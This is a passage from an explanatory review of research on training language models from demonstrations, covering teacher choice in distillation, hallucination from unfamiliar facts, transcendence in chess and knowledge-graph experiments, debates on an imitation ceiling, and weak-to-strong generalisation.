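None of these five papers tests whether a model learns false facts or bad medical advice from its demonstrations, so their results don't justify keeping wrong demonstrations in those areas. If a demonstration gives the wrong short answer to a factual question, such as when a treaty was signed, it contains no sound reasoning for the student to learn, so it is more like a wrong label than a long solution with one mistake. Yu and colleagues come closest to testing this with their science traces. Students trained on incorrect traces did about as well on general knowledge and science tests as students trained on correct ones. Some of the incorrect traces may have contained false scientific claims, but Yu and colleagues report overall accuracy, not whether students repeated those claims.

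Medical advice can resemble a long mathematical solution, with many sound statements around a single error. A model trained on it might learn the layout and most of the content. But if the error is a dangerous dose, a small loss in average accuracy would be a poor measure of the harm to a patient who follows the advice.

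## Does a better expert make a better student?

Developers who need demonstrations usually look for the most accurate expert they can afford. Researchers have tested this choice by asking several teacher models the same questions, training a copy of one student model on each teacher's answers, and comparing the trained students. In most of these tests, the strongest teacher did not produce the strongest student.

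### Same questions, different teachers

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, collected answers to 100,000 instructions from 20 teacher models and used them to train five small base models. Larger teachers often produced worse students than smaller teachers from the same family. In a further test with seven teachers and one student, GPT-4 came last. The student scored 5.7% when trained on GPT-4's answers, 16.2% when trained on Qwen2.5-72B's, and 14.9% when trained on those of the much smaller Gemma 2 9B.

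These scores are win rates against a reference response, with a GPT model as the judge. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 did badly because it writes short answers, which such judges tend to mark down. Length may not be the whole explanation, since GPT-4's student also came last on the one measure that corrects for it. The win rates reflect the judge's preferences more than the correctness of the answers.

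Mathematics provides a more reliable measure. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers write long solutions to the same 5,000 problems and trained five students on each teacher's work. The table shows results for three of the students and lists the teachers in order of their own accuracy. Each figure is an average percentage over four mathematics tests.

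| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
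| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |

Magistral-Small was the least accurate teacher, yet all five students learned more from it than from GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 17 points higher on the same tests. Yang and colleagues compared teachers' scores with their students' scores using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.23, ranging from close to zero for the smallest student to 0.49 for the largest. The accuracy of the demonstrations themselves had a slightly higher correlation with students' scores, at 0.33.

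All 11 teachers were fairly good at mathematics, which limits what these correlations can show. Accuracy would probably predict much more if some teachers could solve only a tenth of the problems.

Other comparisons also show that the best model need not be the best teacher. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 mathematics demonstrations from each of three teachers. The students averaged 71.6% on mathematics with QwQ-32B as the teacher, 64.8% with DeepSeek-R1 and 49.0% with Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus. Yet DeepSeek-R1 outscores QwQ-32B on several tests, including by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Filtering the demonstrations for correctness didn't help. Students scored 61.4% when GPT checked the answers and 64.8% when the researchers discarded the same number of demonstrations at random.

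The newest comparison covers agents, which carry out tasks on a computer over many steps. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 recorded attempts by each of five teacher models. GPT-5.3-Codex did best on the test tasks but was the weakest teacher. Its student fixed 21.7% of a sample of software bugs, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K2.5's student and 26.0% to 33.0% for the students of three GLM models.

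Raoof and colleagues don't explain this result. A very capable agent may finish in fewer steps and so show the student less of the process. That would fit their finding that discarding attempts with fewer than five turns improved the student. The choice of tasks mattered more than the choice of teacher. With one teacher and 95 different sources of tasks, the students' scores on the same bugs ranged from 0% to about 32%.

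### When the teacher is far ahead of the student

A small model may be unable to learn from a much stronger one. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this with students of different sizes. They compared a small teacher with a large one, and a teacher that writes short solutions with one that writes long, self-questioning ones. The table gives each student's average score on five mathematics tests.

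| Qwen2.5 student | Small teacher (3B) | Large teacher (72B) | Short solutions | Long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |

Long solutions clearly hurt the three smallest students and help the others. The evidence about teacher size is weaker, because only the 0.5B student did much better with the small teacher, and the 0.8-point difference for the 1.5B student could be chance.

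Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, found two problems with using this experiment to choose a teacher. First, the training sets included only problems that both teachers had solved. This allows a cleaner comparison of how the teachers write, but it excludes the problems that only the stronger teacher could solve. Second, nobody had compared the students' scores with their scores before training. When Kajitsuka and colleagues did so, they found that most of the students scored worse after training, whichever teacher they learned from.

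A follow-up comparison used 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers were at least 30 percentage points ahead of the students on average. Each student learned from every problem its teacher had solved, and training helped on most tasks. With a 14B and a 72B teacher, the smallest students still tended to learn more from the weaker teacher on eight of the 11 tasks where training worked. With a short-writing and a long-writing teacher, this happened on only two of ten. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, students of every size learned as much or more from it.

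That advantage came mostly from the number of correct demonstrations. On two tasks, the stronger teacher supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many as the weaker one, and most of its lead disappeared once both supplied the same number. Each task had only about 100 test questions and most results come from single runs, so the counts of tasks are approximate.

Li, Yue and colleagues also proposed a remedy of mixing each demonstration from a demanding teacher with several easier ones. A 3B student scored 45.9% when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 40.3% on only long solutions and 43.4% on only short ones. However, Kajitsuka and colleagues report that an earlier remedy, apparently this one, had looked effective largely because its training settings changed the model less.

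A similar effect appears in pretraining, where a student can learn from a teacher's probabilities for each token instead of from written solutions. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that making a teacher larger or training it for longer can produce a worse student. *Ministral 3* (2026), which describes Mistral's small models, reports that the weaker of two teachers was better for pretraining, but that the students benefited from a more capable teacher afterwards.

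### More demonstrations or better ones?

A stronger teacher usually takes more compute to run, so a fair comparison should give each teacher the same amount of compute. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better* (2024) made this comparison and found that many samples from a weaker model can solve more problems, and in more varied ways, than fewer samples from a stronger one. Students trained on the weaker model's data consistently did better.

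Suppose a strong model solves a type of problem 40% of the time, and a weak model solves it 20% of the time at a third of the price. One strong attempt per problem solves 40% of the problems. For the same price, three weak attempts per problem solve 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, at least once. The weak model produces more correct solutions per problem on average (0.6 instead of 0.4), but also more wrong ones (2.4 instead of 0.6). Filtering by final answer removes most of the wrong solutions, but a weaker model is likely to write more solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

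The calculation depends on how often the weaker model succeeds. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, three attempts solve 27% of the problems, and the strong model is the better use of the budget. The calculation also assumes that the attempts fail independently, whereas a systematic error would recur in every one.

The opposite strategy is to collect a few excellent demonstrations. The best-known case for it is *LIMA* (2023), in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65B model on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Zhou and colleagues argued that a model acquires almost all its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning only has to teach it which format and style to use.

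In later work on reasoning, Guha and colleagues found that accuracy kept rising well past 1,000 demonstrations, as they went from 316 to 31,600. Their data also gave better results than two small hand-picked sets, s1.1 and LIMO. The goal may explain the difference, because a model can learn a style of answering from a few examples but seems to need many more to do long calculations reliably.

More demonstrations help most when they include new problems. When Raoof and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 31,600 to 100,000 by repeating the same tasks, the students stopped improving. The students improved again when the researchers used rewritten versions of some tasks, even though the underlying problems were the same. But variety alone did not help in Guha and colleagues' experiment, where students scored about five points higher with programming questions from the two best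 sources than with questions from 16.

### Facts the learner does not know

Even a perfectly correct demonstration can do harm if it contains facts that were absent from the learner's pretraining data. Suppose an expert writes that an obscure composer was born in Graz. A learner that has already learned this fact gets practice in recalling it. Otherwise, the learner can't work out the answer from the question, so it can lower its loss only by memorising this one answer or by becoming more likely to name a plausible city. That tendency to guess carries over to other composers whose birthplace it hasn't learned.

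Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked a model short factual questions many times before training and sorted the facts by its answers:

- highly known, if its most probable answer was always right
- maybe known, if that answer was right only with some prompts
- weakly known, if the right answer appeared only when the model sampled less probable ones
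- unknown, if the right answer never appeared

They then varied the share of unknown facts in the training data. The model learned these facts more slowly than known ones, and the more of them it learned, the more often it got questions wrong that it could previously answer. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned the known facts but few of the unknown ones. The model did best overall after training on facts it maybe knew, rather than those it already knew perfectly.

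The wording of the demonstrations also matters. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang and colleagues found that a model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for unfamiliar questions in training. The model learns to make confident claims if those demonstrations do, or to say "I don't know" if that is how they answer.

These experiments used short questions with single answers, whereas a long solution gives the model more to learn from. They still identify a risk in hiring better experts, because a leading specialist will mention more facts that a small model has never seen. The same demonstration could be harmless to a larger model, so no one can judge the risk from the demonstration alone.

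### Copying the expert's style

Imitation can also make a student seem closer to its teacher in ability than it is. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's responses. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the students closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning that the imitation data barely covered. They had learned to write fluent, confident and well-organised answers without becoming much more accurate. More imitation data did little to change this, whereas starting from a stronger base model helped a lot.

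Crowd workers could not easily see the difference because they rarely checked the facts. The 43% figure in *LIMA* comes from the same kind of judgement, so it doesn't show that the model was as accurate as GPT-4 in those comparisons.

Training a model on another model's output, usually called distillation, has achieved far more since then. Guha and colleagues trained a 7B model on 1.2 million demonstrations from QwQ-32B, without reinforcement learning. The table compares the trained model with the one they started from.

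| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 15.0 | 69.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.0 | 53.3 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 53.0 | 93.5 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 70.8 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench, newer problems (programming) | 16.3 | 51.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6 | 53.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions | 12.7 | 10.2 |

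The student's average on the four mathematics tests rose from 36.7% to 76.5%, a gain too large to be only a change of tone. Yang and colleagues measured 85.2% for its teacher, QwQ-32B, on the same tests, so the student closed roughly four-fifths of the gap, though the comparison is approximate because the two groups ran the tests differently.

The two findings are compatible if a way of writing can itself improve accuracy. Li, Yue and colleagues found that the words whose probability rank changed most after training on strong teachers were mostly markers of style, such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A model that writes "wait" and then checks its work will catch some of its mistakes if it has already learned enough to recognise them, but checking can't supply missing facts. That may be why the score on Humanity's Last Exam, which requires specialist knowledge, did not improve, although the 2.5-point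 fall may be due to chance.

### What predicts a good teacher?

Several methods try to measure how well a teacher's writing suits a particular student. The simplest is to check how much probability the student assigns to the text. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) has each candidate teacher rephrase some sample problems and picks the teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) applies the same idea while the teacher is writing. It repeatedly selects the continuation to which the student assigns the highest probability, then keeps only the solutions that end in a correct answer.

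Familiarity alone has an obvious limit, because a student has little to learn from text that it would have written anyway. Yang and colleagues therefore combine two quantities for each token. The surprisal is the token's contribution to the training loss, −log p. The rank is the token's place in the student's order of preference, so that 1 is its first choice. They add up the ranks over a solution, counting any rank above 100 as 100, and divide by the sum of the surprisals:

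RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal

A low rank–surprisal ratio (RSR) means that the solution suits the student. For a single token, the ratio is the token's rank among the student's predictions divided by its surprisal. A top-ranked token with a probability of 90% has a ratio of 1/0.105, or 9.5, and a fiftieth-ranked token with a probability of 1% has a ratio of 50/4.6, or 10.9. A second-ranked token with a probability of 10% has a much lower ratio of 2/2.3, or 0.87. The measure therefore favours steps that the student would seldom take but still ranks highly.

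RSR had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results across the 11 teachers, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone and 0.23 for the teacher's own accuracy. Choosing teachers in advance by RSR, based on 200 sample solutions from each of six teachers, gave a student average of 48.3%, close to the 48.7% for the best possible choices. Choosing the largest teachers gave 45.7%, and choosing the most familiar ones gave 45.6%.

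The measure needs testing on other data, because Yang and colleagues developed and evaluated it on the same teachers and students, and only for mathematics. Its correlation also drops from 0.86 to 0.70 when ranks are cut off at 50 instead of 100. For general instructions, fit seems to add less. Xu and colleagues' measure, which divides a reward model's score by a penalty for unfamiliar text, had a correlation of 0.89, but the best reward model reached 0.87 without the penalty.

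Coverage is the second thing to look for in a teacher, and accuracy matters partly because it increases coverage. In Kajitsuka and colleagues' experiment, the better teacher produced the better student mainly because it solved more problems, and a cheap teacher can solve as many by making more attempts.

The evidence for consistency is weaker. In theory, when demonstrations solve similar problems in similar ways, the student has less disagreement to average over. When Yang and colleagues picked a random solution from the 11 teachers for each problem, all five students scored 0.4 to 1.3 points below the average for a single teacher. But when they used RSR to pick the solutions, the mixture matched or beat the best single teacher for most students, so a good fit can outweigh the harm from mixing teachers. Consistency can also be harmful when a teacher makes the same mistake every time.

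## Can a model outperform all the experts it imitates?

Most of the students described so far learned from one teacher at a time, but human-written training data usually comes from many people, who make different mistakes and know different things. A model trained on all of it can sometimes do better than any of them.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines what it means for a model to outperform all the experts it imitates. Each of k experts gives answer y to question x with some probability fᵢ(y | x), and a reward function scores every answer. The model achieves transcendence if its expected reward on a test is higher than the best expert's.

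### Why exact imitation cannot do it

Zhang and colleagues start with an ideal learner that has unlimited data and can represent any set of probabilities. A randomly chosen expert answers each training question, so the learner that minimises the loss matches the experts' average:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

If the model samples its answers from f̄, its expected reward is the mean of the experts' expected rewards. With three experts who score 50%, 60% and 70%, the model scores 60%. A mean can't exceed the largest value in it, so this model can't outperform its best expert.

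The proof assumes that the model samples in proportion to its probabilities and that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Transcendence becomes possible if either assumption fails.

### Low temperature as a vote

The sampling temperature, τ, controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers. In ordinary use, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% stay the same at τ = 1, become about 78%, 20% and 2% at τ = 0.5, and become 94%, 6% and 0.1% at τ = 0.25. As τ approaches zero, the most probable answer gets all the probability. (Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proof, with the same limit.)

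The most probable answer under f̄ is the one with the most support among the experts, so sampling at a temperature near zero is effectively a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that transcendence occurs at all sufficiently low temperatures exactly when the winning answer has a higher expected reward than the best expert. As τ falls, the model's expected reward approaches that of the winning answer, so if that answer beats the best expert, the model does too once τ is close enough to zero.

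Experts can split their votes among several answers, so averaging the votes can identify the right answer even when counting first choices would not. For example, one expert might give 55% to wrong answer A and another 55% to wrong answer B, while both give 45% to the right answer. Both experts favour a wrong answer, but the right answer has the highest average, at 45% against 27.5% for each wrong answer.

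A vote among specialists can outperform each of them in the same way. Suppose ten experts are each always right in a different one of ten subjects and guess evenly among 100 possible answers in the other nine. The right answer to any question gets 10% of the vote from the specialist and 0.9% from the others' guesses, while each wrong answer gets 0.9%. The vote is therefore always right, although each expert scores 10.9% on a test that covers all ten subjects equally. Even a single expert's answers are enough for this if all the errors are random guesses.

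To outperform all the experts, a model must outperform the best one, so a vote among the experts can fail when one is far better than the rest and the others outvote her. It can also fail when many experts share a mistake.

### A worked example

Consider a large group of experts who each score 54%. On 80% of the questions, 60% of their answers are right and the rest are split evenly among 40 different wrong answers. On the other 20% of the questions, 30% of their answers are right, 60% make the same mistake, and 10% are spread over ten other wrong answers. The table shows how often a model that has learned these frequencies answers correctly.

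| Temperature | Scattered mistakes (80% of questions) | Shared mistake (20% of questions) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 20% | 83% |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | 6% | 81% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% | 80% |

A model that samples answers in proportion to how often the experts give them scores 54%, the same as the experts. Always choosing the most common answer raises the score to 80%. The score is slightly higher at a temperature of τ = 0.5, since the model still sometimes gives the correct answer when only a minority of experts do.

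Lowering the temperature therefore raises the average score, but it also removes the remaining correct answers to questions on which the experts share a mistake. The vote would still beat these experts if such questions made up as much as 57% of the test, so a better overall score doesn't show that a model is free of its experts' misconceptions.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory by training small language models to play chess. The models, called ChessFormers, had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the text of games from Lichess, an online chess site. The text included the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500.

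Each model then played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, a chess program, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 to 1500, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Both surpassed their training caps only at low temperatures. The third model did not surpass its cap of 1500.

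These ratings come from games against the chess program Stockfish, while the human players earned theirs mainly against people. The researchers reduced this problem by first rating Stockfish on Lichess, where its weakest level came out at 1552, give or take 45 points. An error of that size couldn't explain a gain of more than 400 points.

The next table shows how temperature affected the moves of the model trained on players rated up to 1000. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move and ranked the possible moves.

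| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Chose Stockfish's best move | Chose one of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

The gain averaged only about two percentage points per move, but it exceeded five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player often plays reasonably until one blunder decides the game. If different players blunder in different ways, a vote removes most of the blunders.

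They attribute the third model's failure to a lack of diversity in its data. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, they measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves. The choices were most varied in the games capped at a rating of 1000, less so at 1300 and least at 1500. They propose that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way.

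This explanation is plausible but untested. Stronger players may agree more often just because they find more of the good moves, and the measure can't show whether the most common move is a good one. The measure also covers mainly openings and endgames, because most positions in the middle of a game occur only once. Alternatively, a model of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much beyond 1500 whatever its training data. Training a larger model on the games capped at 1500 would help separate the two explanations.

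Lower temperatures also improved the scores of several pretrained language models on SQuAD 2.0, the reading test that Kabra and colleagues used. That experiment had no experts to compare with the models, so it supports the idea that low temperature removes errors but doesn't demonstrate transcendence.

Voting is less straightforward for written solutions because temperature acts on the next token, not on the final answer. Suppose 60% of solutions are right, with 20% using each of three different openings, while the 40% that are wrong all open the same way. A model that always picks the most probable token will begin the way the wrong solutions do. Sampling many complete solutions and taking the most common final answer avoids this problem but requires more computation.

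### Three ways to outperform the experts

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to experts who write about different subjects and to questions that no expert could answer. It distinguishes three ways a model can outperform the experts it imitates.

| Mode | How the model outperforms its experts | Diversity the data needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill denoising | It gives the most common answer | Experts make different mistakes |
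| Skill selection | It answers each question as the relevant specialists would | Experts know different subjects and write mostly about what they know |
| Skill generalisation | It combines knowledge that no single expert has | Many and varied examples of combining facts |

To test these modes, Abreu and colleagues built a knowledge graph, a network of facts such as who founded a company or where someone was born. They took its structure from Wikidata and replaced all the names with invented ones, so the models couldn't know any of the facts from pretraining. Each simulated expert had its own version of the graph, usually with some facts replaced by false ones of the same type, such as one country for another. Each demonstration was a paragraph of simple sentences about one person, place or thing. After training, the model had to complete sentences from the true graph.

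In the skill denoising experiment, every expert knew the same share of the facts in the graph, and each had different false beliefs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly when it always chose the most probable token. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' accuracy.

The number of experts matters because each one repeats the same false beliefs across paragraphs, so more paragraphs from the same few people would not help the right answer stand out. With five experts who each know 20% of the facts, two or more know a given fact only about 26% of the time. The rest of the time, the right answer has at most one supporter, the same as any of the false ones. With 100 experts, about 20 support the right answer, and the other 80 are split among many false ones.

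When experts write mainly about what they know, a model can outperform all of them through skill selection, even without a low sampling temperature. For example, a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 30% of the time on the other's would each score 60% on a test split evenly between the two. If the specialist writes 80% of the text on each subject, a model that imitates each expert in proportion to how much they wrote on it is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78% of the time.

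For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that transcendence of this kind requires

E[(rₐ − r_b)(gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an expert's expected reward on a question, g is the share of the training text on that question that the expert supplies, and E is the average over the test. The condition requires that, on balance, the better expert on a question also writes more about it. This is necessary but not sufficient for the model to outperform both experts, since one expert might be better than the other on every question.

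The researchers divided the graph into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each expert knew 1% or 10% of all the facts, and a setting called α controlled how closely experts kept to what they knew. At α = 1, an expert who is right about 10% of the facts in an area writes down 10% of the facts there. At α = 0.8, the same expert writes down 28%. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it improved as α rose from 0.8 to 1.

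Abreu and colleagues present skill selection as a way to overcome misconceptions that non-specialists share. But they appear to have created false facts by the same random replacement as before, so the non-specialists in this experiment probably shared few misconceptions. Voting could therefore account for some of the improvement.

People sometimes write about subjects they don't understand. Cunningham (2023) points out in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model which answers questions about water like a hydrologist will also answer questions about astrology like an astrologer. On subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write the most may know the least, he expects imitation to produce worse answers than the average person would give.

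The hardest test, of skill generalisation, used questions that no single expert could answer, such as where a company's founder was born when one expert knows the founder and another knows the birthplace. The experts made no mistakes, so the experiment tested only whether a model can combine correct facts from different sources.

A one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model learned almost all the single facts. It also saw 80,000 examples of combined facts in which one expert knew both parts. On new combinations of facts known by different experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts such as guessing the most common answer of the right type. Rewording the paragraphs in several ways raised the score to 37%. The model scored over 60% when it first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the founder's name, which turns the problem into two questions, each of which some expert can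 answer.

### Does imitation have a ceiling?

A common argument is that a model trained to imitate people can't become more capable than they are, because imitation never requires it. *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) describes a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton that takes a more moderate view. They accept that imitation can reproduce many human abilities, but they expect superhuman intelligence to come from agents that learn from their own experience.

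Whether there is a ceiling depends partly on where one places it. Cunningham lists four increasingly demanding comparisons, although the middle two can come in either order:

- the average error of individual people
- the error of everyone's average answer
- the error of the best single person
- the error of the best answer that anyone gives to each question

Zhang and colleagues' definition corresponds to the level of the best single person. Their chess models show that imitation can pass that level, as do the denoising and selection experiments. A vote among answers can't pass the last level, because at least one of the experts must have given the winning answer. Answers that combine facts in the generalisation experiment do pass it, though the setting is artificial and the accuracy modest. Zhang and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of new abstract reasoning, and Abreu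 and colleagues leave "skill discovery" outside their framework.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) that the ability needed to predict human text is not capped at the human level. Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can multiply 101 by 103 and write "10,403, 101, 103", but a model that has to predict the last two numbers must find the factors of the first. Scientists write down the results of their experiments after seeing them, but a model has to predict those results from the earlier text.

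The argument also applies to mistakes. To predict that a particular person will answer 28 to the bottle problem, a model must capture how that person misreads it, and it may also be able to work out the correct answer, 43. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can play an error-prone character without being as error-prone herself.

Critics of the post object that a training objective shows what would lower the loss, but not what a model of limited size will learn. Some also reject Yudkowsky's claim that the models' task is harder than being a human, arguing that human brains also face prediction problems that they solve imperfectly. In his replies, Yudkowsky defends the narrower claim that having to imitate human text doesn't stop a model from learning abilities that humans lack, and most of his critics accept this.

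Even if a model has such an ability, its answers may not reveal it, because training rewards the answer people would give. Cunningham gives the example of a model that has found a pattern, unknown to astronomers, in astronomical records. If someone asks where Venus will be on a certain date, the model may answer as an astronomer would, with the same errors. If the prompt instead begins a record of where an observer saw Venus on that date, the most probable continuation is the planet's true position.

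*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a similar example. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets without discovering the laws of their motion, but a model trained to predict his notes would do better if it learned those laws. The supplement treats whether current models and data are good enough for this as a separate question.

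It also cites AlphaGo, a program that learned from human games of Go and then beat the best players. However, imitation was only the first stage of AlphaGo's training. The program then improved by playing against itself, and it searched ahead during games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and was stronger still (Google DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo therefore provides little evidence about what imitation alone can achieve. The same is true of recent language models that produce new mathematics, since their developers also train them with reinforcement learning.

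*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) comes closer to testing the Brahe example. The researchers trained a model that accurately predicted the paths of planets. To check whether it had learned Newton's laws, they gave it a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. When the task was to predict the forces on the planets, the model's predictions followed a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. This shows that a model can predict observations well without learning the law behind them, though it doesn't rule out success with other models or more data.

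## What can a strong model learn from a weaker supervisor?

A vote can remove experts' mistakes only if there are many experts and they make different mistakes. A model can also outperform its supervisor if it already knows more about the task. Developers depend on this more as models improve, because fewer people can reliably judge the models' work. For example, if a model writes a long program with a subtle security flaw, the reviewer who labels it safe may be less able than the model to find the flaw.

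To test whether a model can outperform its supervisor in this way, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, used a small language model as a substitute for the fallible human:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels for half of a dataset. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Use it to label the other half, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels.
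4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs if the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measure it by the performance gap recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70%, and the same student trained on correct labels 80%. The student has gained 10 of a possible 20 points, so it has recovered half the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor recovers none of it. The measure is unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor scored 78%, a single point would be half the gap.

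### How much of the gap do students recover?

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained. The largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The table shows the results of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Task | Gap recovered | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from 22 language datasets | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovered more |
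| Finding the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0% with the weakest supervisors, over 40% with some supervisors close to the student in size | Recovered less |
| Predicting which of two ChatGPT responses a person preferred | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Stayed low |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every case, but usually did much worse than they could have with correct labels. Results were poorest on the third task, which matters most for current training methods because developers use such predictions as the reward when training models on preference feedback.

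Different methods helped on different tasks. In chess, it helped to train two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the student, each on labels from the model before it. Intermediate models helped little on the language tasks and not at all on the preference task. For the preference task, Burns and colleagues first trained the student to predict the text of the responses, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the share of the gap recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

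### Stopping before the student copies the supervisor

A small model's mistakes are largely systematic, so a student with enough data and training could learn to predict them and perform no better than its supervisor. Any improvement depends on the student learning the task before it learns those mistakes.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen the whole dataset once. The student was learning what kind of mistake the supervisor makes, not memorising individual examples through repetition, because it had not yet seen any example twice.

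On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, which a developer relying on a weaker supervisor wouldn't have. Stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out questions was about 10 points worse than stopping at the best moment.

Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. This held even in chess, where two models can easily choose different wrong moves. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did.

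### The confidence loss

On the language tasks, the most effective remedy was an extra term in the training loss that rewards the student for trusting its own answers. Let w be the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes", and let s be the student's current answer, rounded to 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". The student then trains towards the target

(1 − α)w + αs

where α is the weight on its own answer. For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so they begin by learning the task from the supervisor's labels. Suppose that the supervisor gives "yes" 80% and the student gives it only 10%. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 20%. The student can keep its answer of "no", whereas ordinary fine-tuning would pull it towards 80%.

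With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also made the student agree less often with the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. It also relies on knowing roughly how often each answer should occur, because it adjusts the rounding threshold so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes".

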